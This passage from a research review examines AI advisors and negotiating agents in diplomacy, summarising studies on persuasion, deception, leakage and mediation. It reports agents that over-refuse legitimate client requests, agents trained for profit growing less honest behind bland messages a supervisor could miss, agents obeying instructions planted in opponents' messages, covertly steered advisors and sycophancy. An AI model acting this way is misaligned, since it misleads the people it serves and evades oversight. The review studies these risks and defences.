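Take a leader who initially puts the country's chance of winning a war at 0.5, which is correct. The personal AI is too optimistic and answers 0.7, and the leader gives all three views equal weight:

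| Official report | Leader's estimate without the personal AI | Leader's estimate with the personal AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, the honest figure | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.44, the best choice if consultation is a coin toss | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| 0.30, the best choice if consultation is certain | 0.40 | 0.50 |

If the rival puts A's chance of winning at 0.35 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, a deal is possible only if A's leader puts that chance at 0.55 or lower. The honest report would make negotiations fail whenever the leader consulted the personal AI, while a report of 0.44 would be just low enough to preserve a deal. An advisor who cares about accuracy may therefore have a reason to give a false report. If the leader doesn't consult the personal AI, however, the false report makes the country look weaker than it is and could lead to needless concessions.

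The model assumes that the leader takes the official report at face value. A leader who discovered that officials were skewing their figures would trust them less, which would give the personal AI even more influence. The model also suggests a better solution, because the advisor's error disappears when it is certain whether the leader will consult the personal AI. If leaders tell their officials what they asked the AI and what it answered, the officials can report their own estimate honestly and explain why the AI's is too high.

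Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting game with 69 participants. In rounds with advice from both an official AI and a personal one, people kept about a third of the weight on their own first judgement and gave some to each advisor. When people had to take an extra step to reach the personal AI, some didn't try, and others tried but failed. The equal weights in the example are therefore plausible, although forecasting tasks for a city manager don't involve the loyalties and suspicions of a cabinet.

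### Safeguards that researchers have tested

Letting people see the advisor fail had the largest measured effect. In a third version of Tao's experiment, the AI gave an absurdly high warning in one of the first four crises. Only 9.1% of these participants launched in the final crisis, about the same as the 8.8% among those who had no AI. But Tao tested them only with a false alarm. They may have learned to check the AI against the indicators, or they may have stopped listening to it, in which case they would also have missed a correct warning. A training exercise for officials should therefore include later cases in which the model is right and the first impression is wrong.

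Immediate feedback also helped. In Li and colleagues' experiment, participants' confidence moved less towards the AI's when they learned after each prediction whether it was correct. Diplomats rarely get such feedback on the judgements that matter most. They could get some by recording their own and the model's forecasts of events that happen within weeks, such as how a country will vote or whether a delegation will attend, and comparing how accurate each was.

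In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, and people relied less on the majority. Wide disagreement, however, confused them and made them worse at judging which advice to use. A ministry might do better with three separately produced assessments than with a long list of opinions, provided that it doesn't order one of the models to dissent, because disagreement on instruction is no more informative than agreement from a model that always agrees.

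Making people commit to an answer before they see the model's advice is a less certain remedy. Zhu and colleagues' coach worked this way, and groups with access to it gained no detectable surplus. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment also answered first, and many still switched to wrong answers. A first answer at least leaves a record of what the person believed before the model replied, and without that record an official can't later find out whether the advice improved the decision.

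## Deception and manipulation through AI negotiators and advisors

In the last example, a leader's personal AI gave too high an estimate, though nobody had tampered with it. People can also use AI to mislead on purpose. A government's agent can deceive the other side, an opponent can deceive that agent or extract its secrets, and an AI advisor can steer its own user because its supplier designed it to or an outsider interfered with it.

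### How far AI changes people's minds

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The models moved them by an average of 9.4 points compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, training and prompt would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who disagreed at the start. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the original change.

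Models persuaded best when prompted to supply facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. But the facts became less reliable as the models became more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. False claims don't seem to explain its success, however, because telling a Llama model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. An agent could probably stay accurate without losing much influence if somebody checked its claims.

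A second set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with professional canvassers and with debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with a neutral chat |
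|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about 10 points |
| AI without these limits | about 13 points |

The AI's advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were very bad at noticing falsehoods, as the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had made things up.

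Five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' influence was no longer detectable. The AI also raised more money for charity, adding about 21 pence to the average donation from a £1 bonus, while the canvassers added 7 pence. The charity result does not extend to every decision about money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how to split a possible lottery prize, either alone or after discussing it with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed their decisions.

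### From opinions to negotiating positions

None of these people was negotiating. They were accountable to no one and lost nothing by agreeing, whereas a diplomat can't concede more than instructions allow, even if persuaded. In the earlier example of the machine, a persuasive buyer might talk the seller's representative down from 90 to 81, but not to 79 if the seller has set a minimum of 80.

Diplomats also expect the other side to argue in its own interest. In Fearon's model, a rational listener learns nothing from an announcement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker, however well it is worded. Ordinary people clearly do not listen this way, but nobody has run the same experiment on diplomats. Diplomats would also have more time to judge what they are told. A delegation that receives 37 claims in writing can have its staff check them overnight, while participants had to judge them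 during a conversation of about 14 minutes.

A government might gain more by persuading the people who set the other side's instructions. Suppose again that B's parliament will reject any treaty that gives A more than 0.5. If A's AI systems persuade enough of B's voters for parliament to accept 0.55, A can ask for more without persuading B's negotiator of anything. The campaign would have to continue until the vote because the effect fades quickly.

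### Agents that mislead other agents

When AI agents bargain with each other, misleading claims are common but have so far brought little profit. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, trade cheap goods such as rice and soap with copies of themselves. In some games, one side knew both reservation values and the other knew only its own. A judge model rated the informed side's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true claims. The uninformed side was slightly too trusting.

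The informed side got less than half of the surplus with every model, although theory predicts that it will take most of it. When a Claude Opus 4.7 seller knew exactly how much the buyer could pay, it got 28% of the surplus and the buyer got 69%. The uninformed side made an ambitious opening offer, and the informed side moved towards it despite having better information. Opening figures also swayed models in the bargaining experiments.

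Training can make agents more profitable and less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to maximise its own gains, without rewarding deception. Its honesty rating fell by up to 0.72 points, and one version of the trained seller pushed the average price above what the buyer could afford. When the researchers trained buyer and seller together, the pair closed fewer deals and lost up to 14% of the surplus in some conditions. The trained model's messages could remain bland while its offers became extreme, so a supervisor who read only the messages could miss the change.

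### What an opponent can learn from an agent

An agent that respects its client's limit may still reveal it to the other side. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open models as agents for a simulated client in disputes over matters such as refunds, rent and medical bills. Depending on the model, the agents accepted a deal worse than the client's limit in 1% to 26% of negotiations, but revealed the limit in 2% to 80%.

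False deadlines and invented legal restrictions made no significant difference, but instructions planted in the opponent's messages did, and the models followed them in 5% to 57% of cases. Reminding one model of its duties did not help significantly. Software designed to block unauthorised agreements stopped almost all of them but could not keep the model from revealing information. Liu tested no frontier models and switched off extended reasoning where possible, so the best current agents may do better.

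The harm from a leak depends on who receives it. In Liu's study, the opponent was a program that offered exactly the client's limit once that limit was revealed. For two models, revealing it lost the client about 30% of the available surplus in negotiations that still ended in a deal. Language models exploit leaked information less effectively. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' informed agents did badly even when given the other side's reservation value, and Cosentino and colleagues found that models often failed to profit from information about an opponent's priorities. A leak to a human negotiator or a conventional program could therefore do much more harm than a leak to another chatbot.

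Newer models also got poor results for users in Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a 2026 test of agents that act for a user. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models almost always completed a purchase, but at prices that gave the seller nearly all the surplus. The seller opened every negotiation with a price above the buyer's limit, which may partly explain this. Manipulative sellers could hardly make the purchases worse, because sellers already got nearly all the surplus. But when the models arranged meetings, manipulative opponents got three of the four to accept clearly worse times than ordinary opponents did.

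Making agents more secretive can also make them less useful to their clients. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models on whether they protected a client's secrets while still doing what the client asked. Nine failed in fewer than 20% of cases. Three failed in 54% to 75% of cases, mainly because they refused the client's legitimate requests, although they leaked less than the others. Every remedy Li and Shi tried either reduced leaks and increased these refusals, or did the reverse. In a negotiation, an agent that won't reveal even its client's priorities could miss a trade that both sides want.

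An agent that says nothing can also reveal its limit through its offers, because concessions usually shrink as a negotiator approaches that limit. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, simulated 3,000 negotiations in which a buyer raised its offers by a fixed formula. Prediction software estimated the buyer's budget to within 5% of the possible range about 83% of the time, compared with 10% for a simple guess. Adding random variation to the offers reduced the software's accuracy to between 33% and 40%, but the share of successful negotiations also fell, from 97% to 90%. Real negotiators are less regular than a formula, so 83% is probably too high for them. Rani also reports that the random offers slightly improved the buyer's result, but the measure is the final price divided by the budget, and a higher value means the buyer paid more.

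The safest way to protect a secret is not to give it to the agent, which can't reveal what it doesn't have. If A's true minimum is 0.4, officials can authorise the agent to accept 0.48 or more and have it ask them about anything lower. This slows the talks, and a watchful opponent may learn something from which offers the agent refers to officials, but A can still agree to a deal at 0.42.

### Advisors with another aim

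The best evidence on AI advisors that steer their own users comes from shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine, and others talked to one of five frontier models. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were in fact sponsored, and participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

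| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, near the top of the results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

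The chatbot was less persuasive when it hid its intention, but its rate was still almost double the search engine's. Warning people made no statistically significant difference to what they chose, which is more worrying for a ministry because disclosure is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest. However, people were choosing between e-books, which may be nearly interchangeable, and a minister who has worked on a border dispute for years would presumably be harder to persuade.

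AI advisors don't need much expertise to steer people's decisions. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 233 people discussed financial and personal decisions with an AI. Advisors with a hidden aim shifted participants' choices, and a model told only to pursue the aim could do as well as one given established psychological tactics.

An advisor can mislead without making a false statement. Suppose a rival is equally likely to be bluffing or serious, and each intelligence report independently points to the truth two times out of three. If three reports suggest a bluff and three suggest the rival is serious, the chance of a bluff is still 50%. But if the advisor passes on only the three that suggest a bluff, a leader who thinks there are no others will put the chance at 89%. Fact-checking the summary would not reveal the omission, but an official could catch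 it by asking how many reports there were and reading a few that were left out.

Suppliers could exploit this on a larger scale. Hackenburg and colleagues argued in their 2026 paper that when both sides of a contest use the same few AI systems, power may shift to the companies that build them, since they decide which positions their models will argue for. This is an argument about what suppliers could do, with no evidence that any has done it in a negotiation. Deliberate bias would also be hard to prove. In the nuclear benchmark, models gave different countries very different advice, but no one has shown that their developers intended this. A ministry that finds its country getting worse advice therefore can't tell from this alone whether the bias is deliberate.

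There is somewhat more evidence that an outsider could interfere with an AI advisor. An advisor that summarises a draft treaty reads text that the other side wrote, and Liu's agents often obeyed instructions planted in such text. Liu tested agents rather than advisors, but advisors read text in the same way. A ministry can reduce the risk by having an official read the original of any important document, and by keeping secret documents away from the model that reads outside ones.

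### Checking an offer against its maker's incentives

One defence against deception is to calculate what each side would gain or lose if the sender broke its promise, however sincere the message sounds. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a detector that does this for Diplomacy. It first translates a message into the moves that the sender promises and requests. Then, using the part of CICERO that estimates how good a position is for each player, it compares what would happen if the players did or didn't follow the proposal.

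Suppose Austria asks Italy to send an army north and promises not to attack in the meantime. The values here are invented for illustration:

| Italy | Austria | Value to Italy | Value to Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the proposal | Keeps its promise | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Keeps to its own plan | Keeps its promise | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Follows the proposal | Attacks | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Keeps to its own plan | Attacks | 0.17 | 0.15 |

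The detector calculates three numbers. The "bait" is what Italy would gain by following an honest proposal (0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05). The "switch" is what Italy would lose if it followed the proposal and Austria attacked (0.25 − 0.12 = 0.13). The "edge" is how much Italy's following the proposal would help Austria if Austria attacked (0.22 − 0.15 = 0.07). A small neural network then combines these numbers with the text of the message to determine whether to flag it as a lie.

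The bait, switch and edge don't measure whether Austria would rather attack than keep its promise. In the example it would, since attacking is worth 0.22 and keeping the promise is worth 0.18. If keeping the promise were worth 0.24, Austria would have no reason to attack, but all three numbers would be the same. Similarly, in the detector's only false alarm in its main test, Germany could have made a short-term gain by betraying Russia but kept its word.

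That test used 1,000 messages from games between humans, and the senders had marked 80 of those messages as lies. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies that the detector flagged.

| Detector | Messages flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive-based detector | 20 | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judging each message directly | 455 | 0.095 | 0.551 |

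Llama 3.1 8B caught more than half of the lies, but it flagged almost half of all messages. Because 8% of the messages were lies, random flagging would have had a precision of 8%, and Llama barely beat that. The incentive-based detector was right about 19 of the 20 messages it flagged. With so few flags, its true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. On a second set of games, which included CICERO as a player, its precision was 73%. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and a frontier model would probably be a much tougher comparison.

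The detector missed 61 of the 80 lies. Of those, 41 were in messages that contained no specific proposal to analyse. False excuses and feigned loyalty, the kinds of deception that Park and colleagues criticised in CICERO, often give the detector nothing to calculate. Wongkamjan and colleagues said they aimed to catch as many lies as possible, so the result is disappointing by that standard. A flag is a strong reason for suspicion, but the absence of one lowers the chance that a message is a lie only from 8% to about 6%.

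A foreign ministry has no program that can reliably value every possible move by a rival, but its officials can still ask how much harm a broken promise would do. The question is useful even when they believe the other side is sincere, because the other side could change its mind next year. If the harm would be great, the remedy is to change the deal so that less depends on the promise, for example by having both sides withdraw in small steps.

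### Deceivers and detectors

Software that tries to detect lies from wording alone has a poor record. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) notes that such tools sometimes beat human judges, but rarely by enough to replace them. In *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), models tried to identify the hidden wolves in the Chinese version of the party game Werewolf and were right 61% to 70% of the time. Separate classifiers also distinguished ordinary villagers from villagers with special roles, even though both are on the same side, so these classifiers had probably learned to recognise roles rather than lies. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) found that a language model was better than people at rewriting false statements so that a detector would accept them as true.

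AI therefore probably gives the deceiver an advantage when the target has to judge a message quickly from its wording, as a voter or an unsupervised AI agent often does. This advantage is smaller when the message promises something specific and the recipient has time to check the facts and the sender's incentives, as a well-staffed delegation usually does. Small states with few diplomats may be the most exposed, because they have the most reason to let an AI agent negotiate alone.

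Lie detectors can also make negotiations fail by flagging honest messages. A negotiator who rejected every message that Llama flagged would have avoided about half of the lies but also rejected 412 of the 920 honest messages. In a real negotiation, some of those would have been offers that both sides preferred to no deal. The incentive-based detector flagged only one honest message. A government that wants agreements as well as protection from lies is usually better off with a detector that misses many lies but rarely flags honest messages.

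## What happens when both sides rely on similar models

Two governments can misjudge the same dispute because the models they consult are wrong, even if neither deceives the other. If both sides' models make the same mistake about the same fact (a common error), a deal usually remains possible. A mirrored error, in which each side's model errs in favour of the side consulting it, can rule out a deal even when the mistakes are equally large.

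### Errors of the same size with opposite effects

Suppose A's true chance of winning a war is 0.5, and fighting would cost each side 0.1.

| What the advisors report | A demands at least | B concedes at most | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Common error: both put A's chance at 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.55 to 0.75 |
| Mirrored error: each puts its own side's chance at 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | none |
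| Both put the cost of war at 0.05 a side | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

The shared error shifts the range in A's favour but leaves it just as wide, so the talks can still succeed. War is really worth 0.4 to B, so B should refuse any deal that gives A more than 0.6, but three quarters of the new range lies above that point. If the two sides settle in the middle of the new range, B gets 0.35, less than the 0.4 it could expect from fighting.

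If the error is mirrored, B hears that its own chance is 0.65, which puts A's at 0.35. The two sides' estimates of A's chance then differ by 0.30, more than the total cost of 0.20, so no deal is acceptable to both.

If B discovers the shared error after signing away 0.65, it still has a reason to break the treaty and fight. Correcting only one side before the talks can prevent a deal. If both advisors had put A's chance of winning at 0.75 and only B then learned the truth, B would concede at most 0.60 while A still demanded at least 0.65.

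If both advisors underestimate the cost of war, negotiations are more likely to fail. When the true cost is 0.10 a side but both advisors put it at 0.05, the two governments can disagree about A's chance of winning by only 0.10 before no deal is acceptable to both. If A puts its chance at 0.55 and B puts A's chance at 0.40, the true costs leave room for deals between 0.45 and 0.50, but the underestimates leave none.

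The advisors may also overlook the same flaw in a treaty. Suppose a ceasefire requires both armies to withdraw ten kilometres from "the front line", but no map shows where that line ran on the day of signing. Both delegations sign, then disagree about where the line was when the troops begin to move. If each advisor misses such a flaw 10% of the time, both miss it 1% of the time if their misses are unrelated, but 10% of the time if they always miss the same flaws.

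### How alike the mistakes are

When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often pick the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of about 14,000 questions and 349 models on another of about 12,000. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Random choice is a fairly weak baseline, because people and models are both more likely to pick some wrong answers than others.

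Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. A shared architecture and similar size also increased agreement. Even after allowing for such similarities, more accurate models had more mistakes in common.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models. Their measure of similarity corrects for how often accurate models agree just by being right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If this happens on 94% of questions instead, the extra 12 percentage points are two thirds of the possible 18, so a simple version of the measure gives 0.67. The full version also takes into account which wrong answers the models favour and how strongly.

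Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. An official who asks one model to check another's memo may therefore get its approval partly because both models tend to make the same mistakes.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as judges whose errors were unrelated would. With that correlation, both advisors in the treaty example would miss the flaw about 6% of the time instead of 1%.

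Buying from another supplier does little to reduce shared errors. In the same study, errors had a correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) also found only small differences. On a mix of benchmarks, the correlation was 0.53 within a company's family of models and 0.46 across families, and on a harder benchmark it was 0.40 and 0.38. Hossain and colleagues did find nearly unrelated errors (0.07) when they paired frontier models with small open ones, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so a ministry that wants an independent second opinion may have to use a less accurate model.

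Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often they all fail together. Chen tested 67 models on 330 maths problems, and every model failed on the same 17 (5.2%). The correlations between pairs predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%.

The closest evidence on treaty texts comes from a test of national law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A delegation that checks a draft with several models should therefore read every objection, even if only one model raises it, rather than just count votes.

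#### Does a hard question explain it?

Some comparisons find much less similarity. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between the error patterns of Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, although several other models in the study closely resembled each other.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise a more basic objection, which is that two models can fail on the same questions just because those questions are hard. When they adjusted for difficulty in the two sets of questions that Kim and colleagues had used, most of the apparent similarity disappeared, and some pairs of models seemed to agree slightly less than expected. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that every model gets wrong because of a shared blind spot would also look hard. They acknowledge that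 their results can't distinguish shared blind spots from difficulty.

If two advisors share a wrong estimate, it shifts the bargaining range whether they erred because the question was hard or because language models tend to make that mistake. The cause matters to a ministry deciding whether to add human analysts, who would probably struggle with a hard question too but could catch a mistake that only language models make. Different advice doesn't prove that the models' mistakes are unrelated. Most pairs of models in the nuclear benchmark differed on escalation, but they could still have misread the same fact.

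#### Similar ideas

Models also give similar answers to questions with no single correct answer, such as when a delegation asks for possible compromises. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and measured how close their answers were in meaning. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 between GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, so a rival that uses a model from its own country may still get similar suggestions.

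Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will look somewhat alike. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8 for similarity. Still, the original study's pairs scored that high two to three times as often. In the critics' own test, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time compared it to a river. Two delegations could therefore easily receive the same proposal. That would make it easier to agree, but both might miss a less obvious deal that suited them better.

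### How one model can mislead both sides in opposite directions

An estimate of who would win a war is a forecast, and similar models may make similar forecasting errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions about world events, and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This is much weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because Spiro calculates an error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the events happened, two forecasters who independently picked probabilities at random would have errors with a correlation of 0.75.

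All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Each side's officials will naturally ask whether their own side would win, so each would tend to overestimate its own chance, whereas they would share the same error if they asked the same question. With GPT-4o's average overestimate of 12 points, each side would put its chance at 0.62 when the true chance is 0.5. Their estimates of A's chance would then be 0.62 and 0.38, and this gap of 0.24 leaves no deal that both would accept. The two sides can therefore make opposite errors even if the model has no tendency to flatter its user.

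These models are old, and their average error may not apply to questions about war. Officials can easily check for this error by asking a model how likely one side is to win, then asking the same about the other side. If the war must have a winner, the two probabilities should add up to 1.

The models' similar tendencies can also mislead both sides about strategy. In a standoff that ends peacefully only if one side gives way, two similar AI advisors may both recommend standing firm. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* that language models did extremely well in coordination games that rewarded similar actions, but were worse than people at keeping their actions different when the games rewarded that.

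Sycophancy is the more familiar source of mirrored error. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four models 1,000 personal disputes, each told once from each side, and asked whether the person telling it was at fault. In one version of a dispute, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the other, the mother asks whether she was wrong to take a much-needed night out.

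DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both parties in 82% of disputes when the researchers used its developer interface, and in 43% when they used its consumer app. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini instead cleared both parties more often in their apps, with a difference of 24 percentage points for ChatGPT-5.3. Two governments that use the same model through different products may therefore get different advice.

Each party's account stressed different facts, so the verdicts could reflect a bias towards the user, the effect of a one-sided story, or both. Governments would supply one-sided stories too, so either cause could lead each side's model to err in that side's favour during a negotiation. But judging who is to blame for a missed dinner is very different from estimating military strength, and the models had no chance to qualify their verdicts.

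### The case for a shared estimate

Relying on similar models could also prevent bargaining failure. Suppose A and B are in a dispute over something worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. A puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts A's chance at 0.3, so A would accept no less than 0.6 and B would offer no more than 0.4. Both then consult the same model, which correctly puts A's chance at 0.5, and each averages that figure with its own estimate. Their estimates become 0.6 and 0.4, which makes an even split just acceptable to both.

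The tool can make a deal possible even if its figure is wrong. If it gives both sides an incorrect figure of 0.65, they arrive at 0.675 and 0.475, which again differ by 0.20, and they can agree on 0.575. Averaging with any common figure halves the disagreement, but the figure's accuracy determines who gets the better terms.

The two governments could still use the estimate for different purposes, A to set its demand and B to decide how much to concede. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) makes a similar point about drug companies, which would not all pursue the same compound just because they used the same algorithm to rank candidates.

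But the tool can only supply a common estimate if both sides give it the same inputs. Suppose it estimates A's chance of winning at 0.5 from public sources, while A has a secret weapon that raises that chance to 0.75. A will demand at least 0.65, but B, trusting the tool, will concede at most 0.60. A has the same reasons to hide or exaggerate its strength in a shared file as in direct talks. A shared tool is therefore most promising where the sides disagree about how to interpret evidence they both already have.

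The tool must also give the same answer whichever side asks, and this can depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with the user's position on the topics most prone to sycophancy 93% of the time when the prompt sounded like a casual chat with a friend. This fell to 5% with neutral wording and 2% when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment. With those two prompts, however, the model mostly declined to support either position, which removes the bias but provides no estimate. The two governments would need to agree on a neutral prompt that asks for a number, and on the exact version of the model.

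Finally, both sides have to trust the supplier. If the supplier secretly favours A, B could lose 0.15 of the prize through the common error in the first table when they settle in the middle, and the talks would go too smoothly to raise suspicion. A would have no reason to point out the mistake. If each government ran the same open model on its own computers, neither would receive a special version, but a bias from training would remain. The governments could test for this bias together by running the model on past disputes with the countries' names swapped.

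No published experiment appears to have given human teams on both sides of a negotiation the same AI advisor. The closest is Zhu and colleagues' chip-trading game, in which access to the same advisor did not detectably benefit the players. The players acted as individuals, and they had no factual dispute that a shared estimate could have narrowed. The researchers also hid from each player whether the others were using the AI. A direct test would give the two teams in each pair conflicting evidence about the same war, then compare pairs that consult one model jointly with pairs that consult it separately.

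## Drafting and mediation: experiments and use by foreign ministries

Two governments that consult the same model together could also ask it to propose terms, and so use it as a mediator. Researchers have tried AI mediation with ordinary citizens, people in a simulated consumer dispute, and peace activists. Foreign ministries mostly use AI to produce text for their own side, and they have published far more about how widely they use it than about whether it improves their negotiations.

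### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's researchers named the best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) ran experiments on the machine with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The participants discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service.

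Groups usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question. Each member first wrote a private opinion, averaging 65 words. A language model used these opinions to draft many candidate group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predictions to choose which drafts the group would see. The members then ranked those statements themselves and privately criticised the winner. The system repeated the process with the critiques included, and the members finally chose between the best first draft and the best revision.

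To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, with some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. It applies only to first drafts, because the experiment had no critique stage for the human mediators. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but not significantly better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

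The critiques helped. Members preferred the revision to the first draft about two thirds of the time. To test whether they simply favoured text they had put more work into, the researchers also had the machine write some revisions without seeing the critiques. Groups ranked the revisions that used the critiques higher.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of members on each side of a question. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average after mediation, which is about the same as one member joining the majority in one of every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 23% to 39%.

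Agreement did not rise in another 75 groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions, so the mediation seems to have done more than expose people to other views. But group members' views converged by a similar amount when a human mediator's statement beat the AI's, so hearing everyone privately and then proposing a common text may matter more than whether a person or an AI writes it.

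The team repeated the experiment with a representative sample of 200 people from the British population. Agreement rose again. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country increased from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change.

#### Objections to the method

Some critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that the choice of training data, target and voting rule reflects a view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández's objection matters more in a negotiation, because whoever picks the voting rule influences which text wins.

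Many people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. Tessler and colleagues told participants that an algorithm wrote the statements, so their results come from people who were willing to accept this.

AI drafting help can improve a political conversation without bringing the participants' positions closer together. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, 2023) gave one person in an online political argument an AI assistant that suggested how to reword messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed position on the policy.

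### Disputes in which people can walk away

The citizens in these experiments lost nothing if they failed to agree. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested mediation with a small amount of money at stake. In the scenario, a buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The two argue about a refund, the bad reviews they have posted about each other, and who should apologise. The 164 people who played the seller divided 100 points among these issues according to how much they cared about each. They could earn a bonus of up to $3 for a deal that matched their priorities, but got none if either side walked away.

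| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal | Opportunities used to suggest a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (GPT-5) | 55 | 47% | 38% |
| None | 59 | 54% | – |
| Novice human | 50 | 58% | 7% |

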